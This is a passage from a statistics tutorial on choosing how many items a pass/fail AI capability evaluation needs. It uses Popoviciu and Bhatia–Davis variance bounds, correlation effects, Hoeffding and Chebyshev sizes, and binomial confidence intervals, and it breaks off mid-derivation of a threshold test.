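# Sizing pass/fail capability evaluations with worst-case variance bounds

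## What must be decided before a test set can be sized

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. In the most common form, an evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, a person or a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the evaluator reports the share of passes. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examines one such evaluation, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 Python code repositories. A model passes a task if it resolves it. Each question or task is an *item*, and its score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

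Good test items are expensive to make. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) mention a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost about $2 million, and observe that specialized tests often have only tens or hundreds of items. An evaluator therefore has to fix the number of items early, sometimes before any model has attempted the test. The right number depends on how much the scores will vary, which is not yet known. Popoviciu's inequality and a refinement by Bhatia and Davis give upper bounds on the variance without any data. Before using them, the evaluator has to decide which variance matters, and that depends on what the score is for.

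### Ten scores

Suppose a model attempts ten items once each and scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. The observed share of passes, 0.7, is an estimate of the expected share, which is called the *pass rate* and written p or μ. Ten other items of the same sort might have given 0.5 or 0.9.

*Variance* measures how widely the scores spread around their average. It is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, which is 0.7 here. The seven passes contribute 0.09 each and the three fails 0.49 each, which adds up to 2.1, or 0.21 per item. When every score is 0 or 1, the pass rate p determines the variance, which always equals p(1 − p), here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

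An average of many scores varies less than a single score. The *standard error* is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of that average over many repetitions of the test, each with fresh items. If the items are independent, it equals √(variance / number of items), which here is √(0.21/10), or about 0.145. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many items.

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true pass rate in 95% of repeated tests. The usual method goes 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed share. For these ten items, that gives 0.42 to 0.98, a range that includes both mediocre and nearly perfect pass rates. Half the width of the interval, 0.28, is the *margin of error*.

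Even that overstates the method's reliability a little, because the method rests on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent scores roughly follow a bell curve, and ten is not many. Bowyer and colleagues point out that if a model passes every item, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. In their simulations, the usual 95% intervals captured the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions. It runs from 0.40 to 0.89 for seven passes out of ten, and from 0.72 to 1 for ten out of ten. With several hundred independent items and a pass rate not too close to 0 or 1, the methods nearly agree, and a planner can use the simpler one.

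An evaluator who wants a verdict instead of a range, for example on whether a model passes more than half of such items, needs to consider the test's power. Penn State's *Power*, a page from a statistics course, defines power as the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis (the default assumption, here a pass rate of one half) when that hypothesis is false. A model with a pass rate of exactly 0.5 will pass eight or more items out of ten about 5.5% of the time by luck, so an evaluator who tolerates a 5% rate of false alarms must require nine. But a model whose true pass rate is 0.7 reaches nine only 15% of the time, which gives the test a power of 15% against a customary target of 80%. The evaluator could therefore conclude very little about such a model from a score below nine.

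### A fixed list or a population of items

The standard error above assumes that the test could have contained ten other items. Whether those other items matter depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, names two possible targets. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the items in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider set of similar items, called the *item population*.

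*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right, model B gets 52, and both would give exactly the same answers again. B is certainly better by two questions on this list, but the result is almost no evidence that B has greater ability, because drawing a different 100 questions would typically change a model's count by about five.

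Wang thinks the fixed list is the right target only in special cases, such as a driving-theory exam with published questions or a set of important open problems. Most capability evaluations are meant to measure performance beyond the listed items. For example, an evaluator who tests whether a model can repair software uses the bugs in the test to learn how well it repairs software in general. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the items as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population".

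The assumption that test items are randomly sampled is convenient, but for most tests it is not literally true. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI progress with 228 pass/fail tasks, mostly in software engineering. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe such tasks as "thought to be sampled" from a relevant distribution, but METR's staff designed the tasks rather than sampling them at random. A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error, but not for the possibility that the people who wrote the items favored tasks that are easy to grade or left out a whole kind of work. Adding more items of the same kind will not fix that.

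The evaluator has to decide how many items to write for precision when the items stand for a population. If only the fixed list matters, the number of items is already set, and the evaluator can gain precision only by running the model on each item several times.

### Two things called per-item variance

"Per-item variance" can mean either the variance of scores across items, which is the 0.21 computed above, or the variance of scores across repeated attempts at a single item. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the model may pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next.

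Two models can have the same pass rate of 0.5 for different reasons. One always passes the same half of the items and always fails the rest, while the other passes every item half of the time. After one attempt per item, their results look alike, since both are zeros and ones with a variance of about 0.25. A second run would show the difference, because only the first model would repeat its results exactly. The first model's variance is all *between-item variance*, which comes from items differing in difficulty, while the second's is all *within-item variance*, which comes from answers differing between attempts.

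Real models fall somewhere in the middle. The variance of their single-attempt scores is the between-item variance plus the average within-item variance. Miller works out the case in which a model's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. The between-item part is then 1/12 and the within-item part 1/6, for a total of 1/4. The total depends only on the pass rate, however it is split between the two parts.

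Even at similar scores, question sets differ in how much of the measured variance comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistency across repeated attempts. NIST compared two groups of questions from a reasoning benchmark on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, difficulty varied less and answers to the same question were less consistent. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents doing office work in simulated software, the correlation between repeated attempts at the same task was 0.48. On the usual reading, about half of the variance in single attempts came from differences between tasks.

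Both parts of the variance create uncertainty about a population of items, but only the within-item part does for a fixed list. The ordinary standard error includes both parts, so it gives intervals that are too wide for a fixed list, as NIST found when it compared methods on real benchmark results. An evaluator can't separate the parts with one attempt per item, but doesn't need to when estimating performance on the population, because the standard error uses their total.

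### Two correlations

So far we have treated the items as independent, but often they are not, because several share a passage of text, a template or a codebase. We call such a group a *family*. The table below divides the ten items into five families of two and adds a second model.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | a | a | b | b | c | c | d | d | e | e |
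| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In model A's row, the two scores are the same in four of the five families. The *within-family correlation*, written ρ_f, is the correlation between one model's scores on two items of the same family. It is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they always agree, and here it is about 0.52. Because the second item in a family partly repeats the first, the ten items give less information than ten independent ones would. The correction for families that Miller recommends raises the standard error of model A's score from 0.145 to 0.179. The variance of the individual scores stays at 0.21, so a ceiling on that variance does not account for family effects.

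In the two rows, the models get the same score on seven items, and exactly one model passes each of the other three, so the *disagreement rate* ψ is 0.3. The *cross-model correlation* ρ_m is the correlation, across items, between the two models' scores on the same item. Here it is about 0.36. The difference between the models' overall scores is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 in A's favor. The correlation affects the uncertainty of this difference but not the standard error of either model's own score.

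If the models had taken separate tests, their variances of 0.21 and 0.24 would add up to 0.45 per item. On a shared test, both models tend to score lower on hard items, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The variance of the item-by-item differences is only 0.29. If we ignore families for now, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.21 to 0.17.

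Positive correlation is thus bad news in one place and good news in the other. A high ρ_f makes a single score less certain, and a high ρ_m makes a comparison more certain. Comparisons do not escape family effects entirely, because one model's advantage may itself be concentrated in a few families. (Ten items are of course far too few to estimate either correlation; the figures only show the arithmetic.)

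METR's tasks have this structure on a larger scale. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families among the 228 tasks, with several runs of each model per task. To get confidence intervals, METR (2026) resamples its data many times, drawing first families, then tasks, then attempts, so that the intervals reflect variation at all three levels. This procedure requires results, which a planner does not yet have.

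### Where the variance can come from

A planner starts from the margin of error and works backwards. The margin is 1.96 × √(variance / n), where n is the number of items. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 / margin)² × variance.

The evaluator chooses the margin and the confidence level fixes the 1.96, so only the variance remains to be decided. Formulas for threshold tests and comparisons replace the margin with power and the smallest difference of interest, but they also need a variance. Its value can change the required sample size considerably. In an example from Penn State's *Computing Necessary Sample Size*, a margin of 0.04 requires 601 observations if the proportion is 0.5, and 451 if it is 0.25.

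One source is a pilot, a small first run on some of the items. It measures the right thing, but it costs money and needs finished items and a working model. In one of Qiu's experiments, on templated math problems, the pilot took 2,560 model calls, while the 100-problem evaluation it was meant to plan took 1,600. Qiu concludes that a pilot of this kind is worth running only if many later evaluations reuse its results.

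Reusing earlier data takes less work than collecting new data. Miller suggests estimating the variances from previous evaluations, and on SWE-bench Verified, where results for many systems are public, Qiu found that three earlier submissions were nearly as useful for planning as ten. This requires that somebody has already run the test. Correlations also depend on the model as much as on the test, so estimates from old models may fit a new one badly.

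The remaining option is to use an upper bound on the variance. Virginia Tech's *Behavior of Confidence Intervals for a Proportion*, a textbook chapter, advises students who have no earlier sample to use either their best guess at p or the "conservative" value 0.5, where p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25. A wrong guess can make the test too small. Using the maximum avoids underestimating the variance of single scores, but the test may include more items than it needs. This bound does not account for either correlation.

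Suppose a team has written 600 coding tasks in 120 families of five, each family built around one codebase, and has not yet run a model on any of the tasks. The team wants to know how precisely the tasks can measure one model's pass rate, and how small a difference between two models' pass rates they can detect.

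## The two variance inequalities applied to pass/fail scores

The team with 600 untested coding tasks does not know how any model will do on them, but it knows that every score will be between 0 and 1, and that range alone limits the variance. *Popoviciu's inequality* gives an upper bound on the variance using only the range of the scores. The *Bhatia–Davis inequality* also uses information about their mean, which can make the bound tighter.

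### Statements and proofs

Let X be a score that always lies between a lowest value m and a highest value M, with mean μ and variance σ². The Bhatia–Davis bound is

σ² ≤ (M − μ)(μ − m),

and the Popoviciu bound is

σ² ≤ (M − m)²/4.

The proof of the first takes a few lines. Neither M − X nor X − m can be negative, so their product can't be negative either, and nor can the average of that product over all possible scores. Multiplying out, and using the fact that the average of X² is σ² + μ², we get

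average of (M − X)(X − m) = (M − μ)(μ − m) − σ².

The left side is at least zero, so σ² is at most (M − μ)(μ − m).

The Popoviciu bound is the largest value the Bhatia–Davis bound can take as the mean μ varies. The factors M − μ and μ − m add up to M − m, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The factors are equal when μ is halfway between m and M. Each is then (M − m)/2, and their product is (M − m)²/4.

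A direct proof also appears in *The Laguerre-Samuelson Inequality with Extensions and Applications in Statistics and Matrix Theory* (Jensen, 1999), which takes it from a 1962 note by H. E. Guterman. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the average squared distance from any other point is larger. No score is further than half the range from the midpoint of the range, so the average squared distance from the midpoint is at most the square of half the range. The variance therefore has the same upper bound, so the standard deviation never exceeds half the range.

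The first proof also shows when the bounds are exact. The Bhatia–Davis bound equals the variance when (M − X)(X − m) is always zero, which means X takes only the values m and M. For the Popoviciu bound to be exact, X must also take each value half the time.

For a given mean, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 vary most when they are all at the two ends. Replacing a score of 0.6 with a lottery that gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise keeps the mean at 0.6 but adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to the variance. The variance can be increased in the same way for any score strictly between 0 and 1.

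### Scores of 0 and 1

Pass/fail scores are always at one end or the other, with m = 0 and M = 1. The product X(1 − X) is therefore zero for every item, and the Bhatia–Davis inequality becomes an equation:

σ² = μ(1 − μ).

For pass/fail scores, the Bhatia–Davis bound μ(1 − μ) is the exact variance, the same p(1 − p) that gave 0.21 for the ten scores in the first section. No sharper bound is possible, and a planner who already knows the pass rate learns nothing new from the inequality. The Popoviciu bound of 1/4 is the largest value that μ(1 − μ) can take, so any gain from using the Bhatia–Davis bound instead comes from knowing the pass rate.

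| Pass rate μ | Variance μ(1 − μ) | Share of the maximum (0.25) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 84% | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 36% | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 19% | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 4% | 0.10 |

Pass rates below one half mirror those above it, so 0.3 gives the same variance as 0.7.

The variance μ(1 − μ) changes little when the pass rate μ is near one half. It equals 1/4 − (μ − 1/2)², so it falls below its maximum of 0.25 by the square of the distance between μ and one half. The variance is 0.24 at a pass rate of 0.6 and 0.21, or 84% of the maximum, at 0.7. It drops quickly only at pass rates further from one half.

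The number of items needed for a given margin of error is proportional to the variance, so the third column also shows how many items an evaluator needs compared with the worst case. An evaluator who correctly predicts a pass rate of 0.7 can use 16% fewer items, and one who correctly predicts 0.9 can use 64% fewer.

The savings at pass rates near 1 assume that the evaluator still wants the same margin, which is often untrue. If a model passes about 99% of items, the evaluator may need to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one, and a margin of 0.04 is too wide for that. Uncertainty relative to the failure rate grows as failures become rarer. The variance divided by the square of the failure rate is 1 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 99 at a pass rate of 0.99. A pass rate of 0.5 is therefore the worst case for a margin stated in percentage points, but not for one stated as a fraction of the failure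 rate.

### Using a range of plausible pass rates

Before the first run, a planner does not know the pass rate but may be able to justify a range for it. The safe choice is the value in the range nearest one half, because the variance increases as the pass rate approaches one half. If the range includes one half, the bound is 1/4, the same as without a range.

Suppose the coding team expects a pass rate between 0.75 and 0.95, because similar models passed about that share of similar tasks. The variance is highest at 0.75, the value in that range nearest one half, where it is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Planning with this variance requires a quarter fewer items than planning with the worst case of 0.25. If the team instead used the middle of the range, 0.85, it would plan for a variance of 0.1275. A true pass rate of 0.75 would then make the variance 47% higher than planned and the margin of error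 21% wider, even though the team's range was correct.

Many ranges reduce the number of items too little to be worth justifying. For example, a range of 0.6 to 0.9 gives a bound of 0.24, which reduces the number of items by 4%. A reduction of more than a third requires the whole range to lie above about 0.8 or below about 0.2.

The range also has to cover every model the test is meant for. If today's models pass 10% of a hard test, the variance is 0.09. If the test stays in use until models pass 90%, pass rates will cross one half on the way, and the standard error there will be two thirds larger than at the start. I think sizing a long-lived test for today's low pass rate would be a mistake, and using the worst-case variance of 1/4 avoids it with little extra justification.

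The variance bound of 1/4 follows from the scoring rule alone, so it always holds. The bound of 0.1875 is less certain because it also depends on a predicted pass rate. If the coding team's model passes only 60% of the tasks, the variance will be 0.24, which is 28% more than the plan allowed for.

### Partial credit

Some evaluations give fractions of a point, such as the share of automated checks that a model's code passes. As long as every score lies between 0 and 1, both bounds still hold, but they may be much too high.

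Here are ten tasks scored this way: 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3. The mean is 0.7, as it was for the ten pass/fail scores. The average of the squared scores is 0.55, so the variance is 0.55 − 0.7² = 0.06. The Bhatia–Davis bound is 0.21 and the Popoviciu bound is 0.25. A team that planned with 0.25 would write about four times as many tasks as it needed.

The proof shows that the difference between 0.21 and 0.06 is the average of X(1 − X) over the ten tasks, which is 0.15. X(1 − X) is 0 for a full mark, 0.16 for a score of 0.8, and at most 0.25 for any score. If no more than one task in ten earns a fractional score, the average is at most 0.025, so the Bhatia–Davis bound is nearly exact and partial credit hardly matters to a planner.

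Tighter bounds exist for scores that cluster around a single value. *A Characterization of Discrete Unimodality*, a paper from the early 1990s, derives variance bounds for a large class of single-peaked distributions and finds them generally tighter than earlier ones. Scores on coding tasks may instead have two peaks, because a program that works tends to pass all the checks and one that doesn't run passes none. A planner without earlier results can't tell which shape to expect, so 1/4 remains the safe value.

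The bounds also change with the scale. If an evaluator gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, the range is 2 and the Popoviciu bound is 2²/4 = 1, four times the value for pass/fail scores. On a rubric from 0 to 4 points the bound is 4, but only because the unit is smaller. Dividing every score by 4 returns the bound to 1/4. The planner has to state the margin of error in the same unit as the scores.

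### Population variance and sample variance

In both inequalities, σ² is the variance of the whole distribution of scores. The bounds also hold for a finite list if we add up the squared distances from the mean and divide by n, the number of scores. Statistical programs often divide by n − 1 instead, and the result can exceed 1/4.

The divisor is n − 1 because a sample's scores lie closer, on average, to their own mean than to the population mean. Dividing by n therefore gives estimates that are too low on average, and dividing by n − 1 corrects this. For the ten pass/fail scores, dividing by 9 instead of 10 raises the variance from 0.21 to 0.233.

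When exactly half of the scores are passes, the variance estimate with divisor n − 1 is n/(4(n − 1)), which is 0.5 for two items, 0.278 for ten, and 0.2504 for 600. An evaluator can correctly get 0.278 from a pilot of ten items because Popoviciu's inequality limits the population variance to 1/4 but doesn't limit this estimate. For planning, the maximum population variance is still 1/4.

The two divisors are easy to mix up. Muñoz (2025), in *Standardized Descriptive Index for Measuring Psychometric Indicator Deviation and Uncertainty*, states Popoviciu's inequality correctly for a divisor of n, then applies it to a standard deviation calculated with n − 1. Muñoz concludes that the standard deviation of answers on a scale from 1 to 5 cannot exceed 2. But if two people answer 1 and 5, the squared distances from their mean of 3 add up to 8, and dividing by n − 1 = 1 gives a standard deviation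 of about 2.83.

### Where the inequalities came from

None of this began with tests, and Popoviciu's part of it did not begin with statistics. Popoviciu (1935), in *On algebraic equations having all their roots real*, studied polynomials of the form xⁿ + a₁xⁿ⁻¹ + a₂xⁿ⁻² + … whose roots are all real numbers. The coefficients a₁ and a₂ determine the sum of the roots and the sum of their squares. Popoviciu wanted to know how short an interval could contain all the roots, given only those two coefficients. For even n, the answer is that the interval must have a length of at least

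(2/n)√Δ, where Δ = (n − 1)a₁² − 2na₂.

Δ is n² times the variance of the roots, although the paper does not put it this way. The result therefore means that the range of the roots is at least twice their standard deviation, which is the Popoviciu bound rearranged as a lower bound on the range.

We can check this with four pass/fail scores, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The polynomial with these roots is x²(x − 1)² = x⁴ − 2x³ + x², so a₁ = −2 and a₂ = 1. Then Δ = 3 × 4 − 8 × 1 = 4, and the shortest possible interval has length (2/4) × 2 = 1. The scores span this minimum length because half of them are at each end.

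Popoviciu also gave a slightly stronger result for odd n, since an odd number of roots can't split evenly between the two ends. For nine pass/fail scores, the variance is at most 20/81, or about 0.247.

Muñoz dates the paper to 1933, while most references give 1935. According to the paper's heading, the journal *Mathematica* received it on 1 September 1933 but printed it in its ninth volume, in 1935. Statisticians later found the same limit while studying the ratio of a sample's range to its standard deviation. Jensen credits G. W. Thomson (1955) and H. D. Brunk (1959) with showing that this ratio can't be less than 2.

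The variance bound that uses the mean appeared in survey sampling. In 1966 J. Muilwijk published a one-page note in the Indian statistics journal *Sankhyā* on a theorem by M. N. Murthy and V. K. Sethi. The references in the encyclopedia entry *Bhatia–Davis inequality* list their 1965 work on self-weighting surveys, in which every sampled unit counts equally in the totals. *Variance upper bounds and a probability inequality* gives Muilwijk's bound for whole-number scores from 0 to N as (N − μ)μ, where μ is the mean. It dates the note to 1969, but *A Characterization of Discrete Unimodality* cites the volume and page in *Sankhyā* for 1966. With N = 1, the bound becomes μ(1 − μ), the expression for pass/fail scores.

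The inequality is nevertheless named after Bhatia and Davis, whose article *A better bound on the variance* appeared in the *American Mathematical Monthly* in 2000. Jensen, who read the article in manuscript, describes the inequality as a special case of a theorem about C*-algebras, which are systems of objects, such as matrices, that one can add and multiply much like numbers. The theorem concerns a class of maps between such systems, and averaging a random quantity is a simple example. Jensen had not found the bound stated explicitly anywhere else, although Muilwijk's note had appeared 33 years earlier.

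Survey statisticians still work with worst cases of this kind. In *Minimax unbiased estimation for finite populations with bounded outcomes*, Aronow and Lopatto (2026) study how to estimate a population total from a sample when they know only a lower and an upper limit for each unit's value. For any given way of drawing the sample, they prove a minimum for the worst-case squared error of an unbiased estimate. An estimate can reach that minimum only if the selection of any unit is independent of the selection of any other. In that case, the best method first assumes every unit is at the midpoint of its range, then uses the sampled units to correct the total. For pass/fail items the midpoint is one half, which is also the pass rate a planner assumes when using 1/4 as the variance.

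### One score at a time

Both inequalities bound the variance of a single score. To size a test, the planner needs the variance of an average over many items, which also depends on how the scores are correlated.

Applying Popoviciu's inequality directly to the average does not help, because the bound is the same for any number of tasks. The share of the 600 coding tasks that a model passes is between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4. Planners get the much smaller figure of 0.25/600, or about 0.0004, by dividing the bound for a single task by the number of tasks, which is valid only if the scores are uncorrelated. If the scores are perfectly correlated, so that a model passes either all the tasks or none, the average has the same variance as a single task, and the other 599 tasks add no information.

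The coding team's tasks, in 120 families of five, lie somewhere between these extremes, but the range of the scores doesn't indicate where. It also doesn't indicate how often two models will get different results on a task, which determines the variance of the difference between their scores.

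## How many items one model's score needs

Evaluators usually use a single model's score either to estimate its pass rate within a stated margin of error, such as 5 percentage points, or to decide whether the pass rate is above or below a threshold, such as 10% on tasks that require a dangerous skill. The worst-case variance of 1/4 works well for planning an estimate, but it is often far too high for a threshold decision, because the threshold itself limits the variance.

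All the sizes below assume that the items are independent draws from a large population, the model attempts each item once, and the evaluator fixes the number of items in advance and does not stop early. The independence assumption matters most. When Qiu drew 100 math problems from only ten templates, 95% intervals that assumed independence contained the target just 51% of the time.

### A stated margin of error

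Write ε for the margin and z for the 1.96 that goes with 95% confidence. Putting 1/4 for the variance in the formula from the first section gives

n = z²/(4ε²).

At 95% confidence, a margin of error of ε requires 0.96/ε² items in the worst case. A planner can round this up to 1/ε², which is slightly cautious. A margin of 5 percentage points then takes about 400 items, and a margin of 1 point takes about 10,000.

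The value 1.96 relies on the bell-curve approximation, but two inequalities give sample sizes without that approximation. If α (0.05 here) is the largest acceptable chance that the score differs from the true pass rate by ε or more, *Hoeffding's inequality* gives n = ln(2/α)/(2ε²), and *Chebyshev's inequality*, with a variance of 1/4, gives n = 1/(4αε²).

| Margin | Normal approximation | Hoeffding | Chebyshev |
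|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 385 | 738 | 2,000 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 2,050 | 5,556 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 18,445 | 50,000 |

At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.9 times as many items as the normal approximation, and Chebyshev's inequality requires 5.2 times as many. The ratio for Chebyshev's inequality grows with the confidence level, reaching 15 at 99%.

The coding team already has its 600 tasks, so it can solve the formulas for the margin instead of the number of tasks. If the tasks were independent, the worst-case margin would be 4.0 points by the normal approximation, 5.5 by Hoeffding and 9.1 by Chebyshev.

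### Why the sizes differ so much

All three columns use the same upper bound on the variance. They differ in what else they assume about the scores.

Chebyshev's inequality requires the weakest assumptions, since the items need only be uncorrelated, not fully independent. Suppose the observed share misses the pass rate by ε or more with probability α. Those misses contribute at least αε² to the average squared error of the observed share. This average is the variance of the share, which is at most 1/(4n) for uncorrelated items. So α is at most 1/(4nε²), and setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula n = 1/(4αε²).

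Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proves that Chebyshev's inequality is nearly the best possible for an average when only the variance is known. For example, suppose 385 scores have a variance of 1/4 but no upper or lower limit. Nearly all of them are 0, and about one in 1,480 is either 19.25 or −19.25. A single extreme score moves the average by 0.05, or 5 points, and the test has a 20% chance of containing exactly one. The average therefore misses its true value by 5 points or more at least 20% of the time, compared with 5% under the normal approximation. With 2,000 scores of the same kind and suitably larger extremes, Catoni's result gives a miss rate of at least 4.8%, just under Chebyshev's limit of 5%.

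Pass/fail scores can't behave like this, because every score lies between 0 and 1. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses this fact. It replaces the total error with e^(λ × error), where λ is a positive number, so the quantity grows very quickly with the error. For independent items, the average of this quantity is a product of one factor per item. Let K(λ) be the logarithm of one item's factor. K and its slope are both zero at λ = 0, and K's second derivative is the variance of the item's score after reweighting to make high values more likely. The reweighted score still lies between 0 and 1, so Popoviciu's bound limits its variance to 1/4. Integrating twice from λ = 0 then shows that K(λ) is at most λ²/8.

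The chance that the observed share is too high by ε or more is at most e^(nλ²/8 − nλε). This bound is smallest when λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Doubling it to include shares that are too low, and setting the result equal to α, gives Hoeffding's formula. The formula holds for any number of independent scores between 0 and 1, including partial credit.

The normal approximation adds the assumption that the average follows a bell curve. Two polling lectures from MIT OpenCourseWare show how much difference this makes. In their example, a pollster asks 10,000 people a question and wants to be within one percentage point of the true share. With the worst-case variance, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the chance of a larger error is at most 25%. With the same variance, the normal approximation gives an estimate of about 4.6%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 27% for this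 poll, slightly weaker than Chebyshev's, but it is the stronger of the two when the tolerated error rate is below about 23%, as it nearly always is in practice.

Both guarantees are very conservative for pass/fail items. If the true pass rate is 0.5, the measured rate is off by more than 5 points in fewer than 1% of tests with Hoeffding's 738 items, and in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tests with Chebyshev's 2,000.

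### The exact size for pass/fail items

The number of passes among n independent items follows the *binomial distribution*, so a planner can calculate the exact chance of a large error for any given pass rate. But the pass rate is unknown and could take infinitely many values. Chen (2007), in *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimation of Binomial Parameters*, proves that checking a finite list of them is enough. The chance that the observed share of passes falls within ε of the pass rate is lowest either at an end of the range of possible pass rates or at a rate exactly ε away from some possible observed share. For 391 items, that leaves fewer than 800 values, which a computer can check one by one before moving to the next n.

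Chen's exact minimum at 95% confidence is 101 items for a margin of 10 points, 391 for 5 points and 9,651 for 1 point. The normal approximation gives slightly lower counts of 97, 385 and 9,604. Using 385 items instead of 391 lowers the chance that the score is within 5 points of the true pass rate to about 94.7% at the least favorable pass rates.

The normal approximation is accurate enough for planning at these sizes. A strict guarantee for pass/fail items requires six more items with the exact binomial calculation, compared with 353 more with Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for partial credit, where the binomial distribution does not apply.

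### Using a high or low pass rate

Suppose the pass rate is safely above 0.9. The Bhatia–Davis bound then limits the variance to 0.09, and a margin of 3 points takes

n = 1.96² × 0.09/0.03² ≈ 385 items,

down from 1,068. The worst case for a margin of 5 points also takes 385 items, because 0.09/0.03² and 0.25/0.05² are both 100. The two plans describe the same test, so an evaluator who wrongly expected a pass rate above 0.9 knows how bad the error can be. At a true pass rate of 0.8, the margin is 4 points instead of 3, and it can't exceed about 5 points at any pass rate.

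Hoeffding's formula still gives 2,050 items because it does not use the pass rate. Replacing λ²/8 in its proof with the exact value for a pass/fail item reduces the number of items needed for the same guarantee to about 800 when the pass rate is at least 0.9. Chen's exact method also accepts a range of pass rates. Chen warns that the normal approximation can fall well short of its stated confidence when the true rate is known to be small, so the exact method is worth using for very easy or very hard tests.

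### Intervals for small tests

The planned margin of error is only as reliable as the interval the evaluator later calculates. The usual interval estimates the variance by putting the observed share of passes into p(1 − p), and on a small test that estimate can be badly wrong even though the worst-case plan was sound.

Bowyer and colleagues measured how often this happens. They drew 100 true pass rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each pass rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for 80,000 tests in all. Because they knew the true pass rates, they could count how often each kind of interval contained them. They repeated the simulation five times with new random numbers.

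With 100 items, the usual 95% interval captured the true rate 92.5% of the time (see the first section). Bowyer and colleagues point out that 92.5% confidence on a bell curve corresponds to a multiplier of 1.78, not the 1.96 used for 95%. *Bootstrap* intervals, made by resampling the observed scores thousands of times, also captured the true rate less than 95% of the time.

Much of the shortfall comes from tests on which the model passes every item or none, because the usual interval then has zero width. If pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, every possible number of passes is equally likely, so the model passes all or none of the items on half of three-item tests, 18% of ten-item tests and 2% of 100-item tests. That 2% is still most of the gap between 95% and 92.5%. The interval misses most often when the true pass rate is near 0 or 1. With 100 items, it contains a true rate of 0.5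 about 94% of the time, but a true rate of 0.02 only about 87% of the time.

The usual interval can also extend below 0% or above 100%. On a 20-question tool-use test that Bowyer and colleagues examined, this happens whenever a model passes 1 to 3 or 17 to 19 questions.

The Wilson interval is one of the two replacements they recommend. It contains every pass rate p for which the observed share lies within z = 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p. Its half-width is largest when the observed share is one half, where it equals z/(2√(n + z²)). This is slightly less than the planned margin ε when n = z²/(4ε²), so a test of that size never gives a Wilson interval wider than intended. For a margin of 5 percentage points, 381 items are enough.

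The other replacement is a Bayesian interval. It treats every pass rate as equally likely before the test, updates those probabilities with the results, and takes the middle 95% of the updated distribution. After s passes and f fails, that distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), which most statistical software can calculate. Ten passes out of ten give a range from 0.715 to 0.998.

The simulations somewhat favor this Bayesian interval because they draw the true pass rates from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. A 95% Bayesian interval then contains the true pass rate 95% of the time on average, by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, including ones in which models tend to do very well or very badly, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones. But an average over pass rates can hide poor results at particular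 rates.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* protects against that. It excludes a pass rate only if that rate would have at most a 2.5% chance of producing as many passes as observed or more, or at most a 2.5% chance of producing as few or fewer. It therefore contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary. For ten passes out of ten, it runs from 0.69 to 1. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the shorter intervals, which is reasonable for a leaderboard, but an evaluator who must rule out a dangerous pass rate has good reason to accept the extra width. In a worst-case plan with a margin of 5 points, using Clopper–Pearson requires roughly 20 more items.

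### A verdict against a threshold

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model passes fewer than 10% of the tasks in a dangerous field, and believes the true rate is about 5%. The null hypothesis is a pass rate of p₀ = 0.10, and the alternative is p₁ = 0.05. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model at p₀ and wants 80% power to clear one at p₁.

The question specifies both pass rates, so both variances are known before any model has run, and a pilot can't improve on them. The variances are 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

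To find the size, let c be the observed share below which the evaluator clears the model. If the true rate is p₀, the share should fall below c only 5% of the time, so c must lie 1.645 standard errors below p₀. If the true rate is p₁, the share should fall below c 80% of the time, so c must lie 0.842 standard errors above p₁. The two standard errors must therefore fit into the gap between p₀ and p₁. Writing q for 1 − p, this gives

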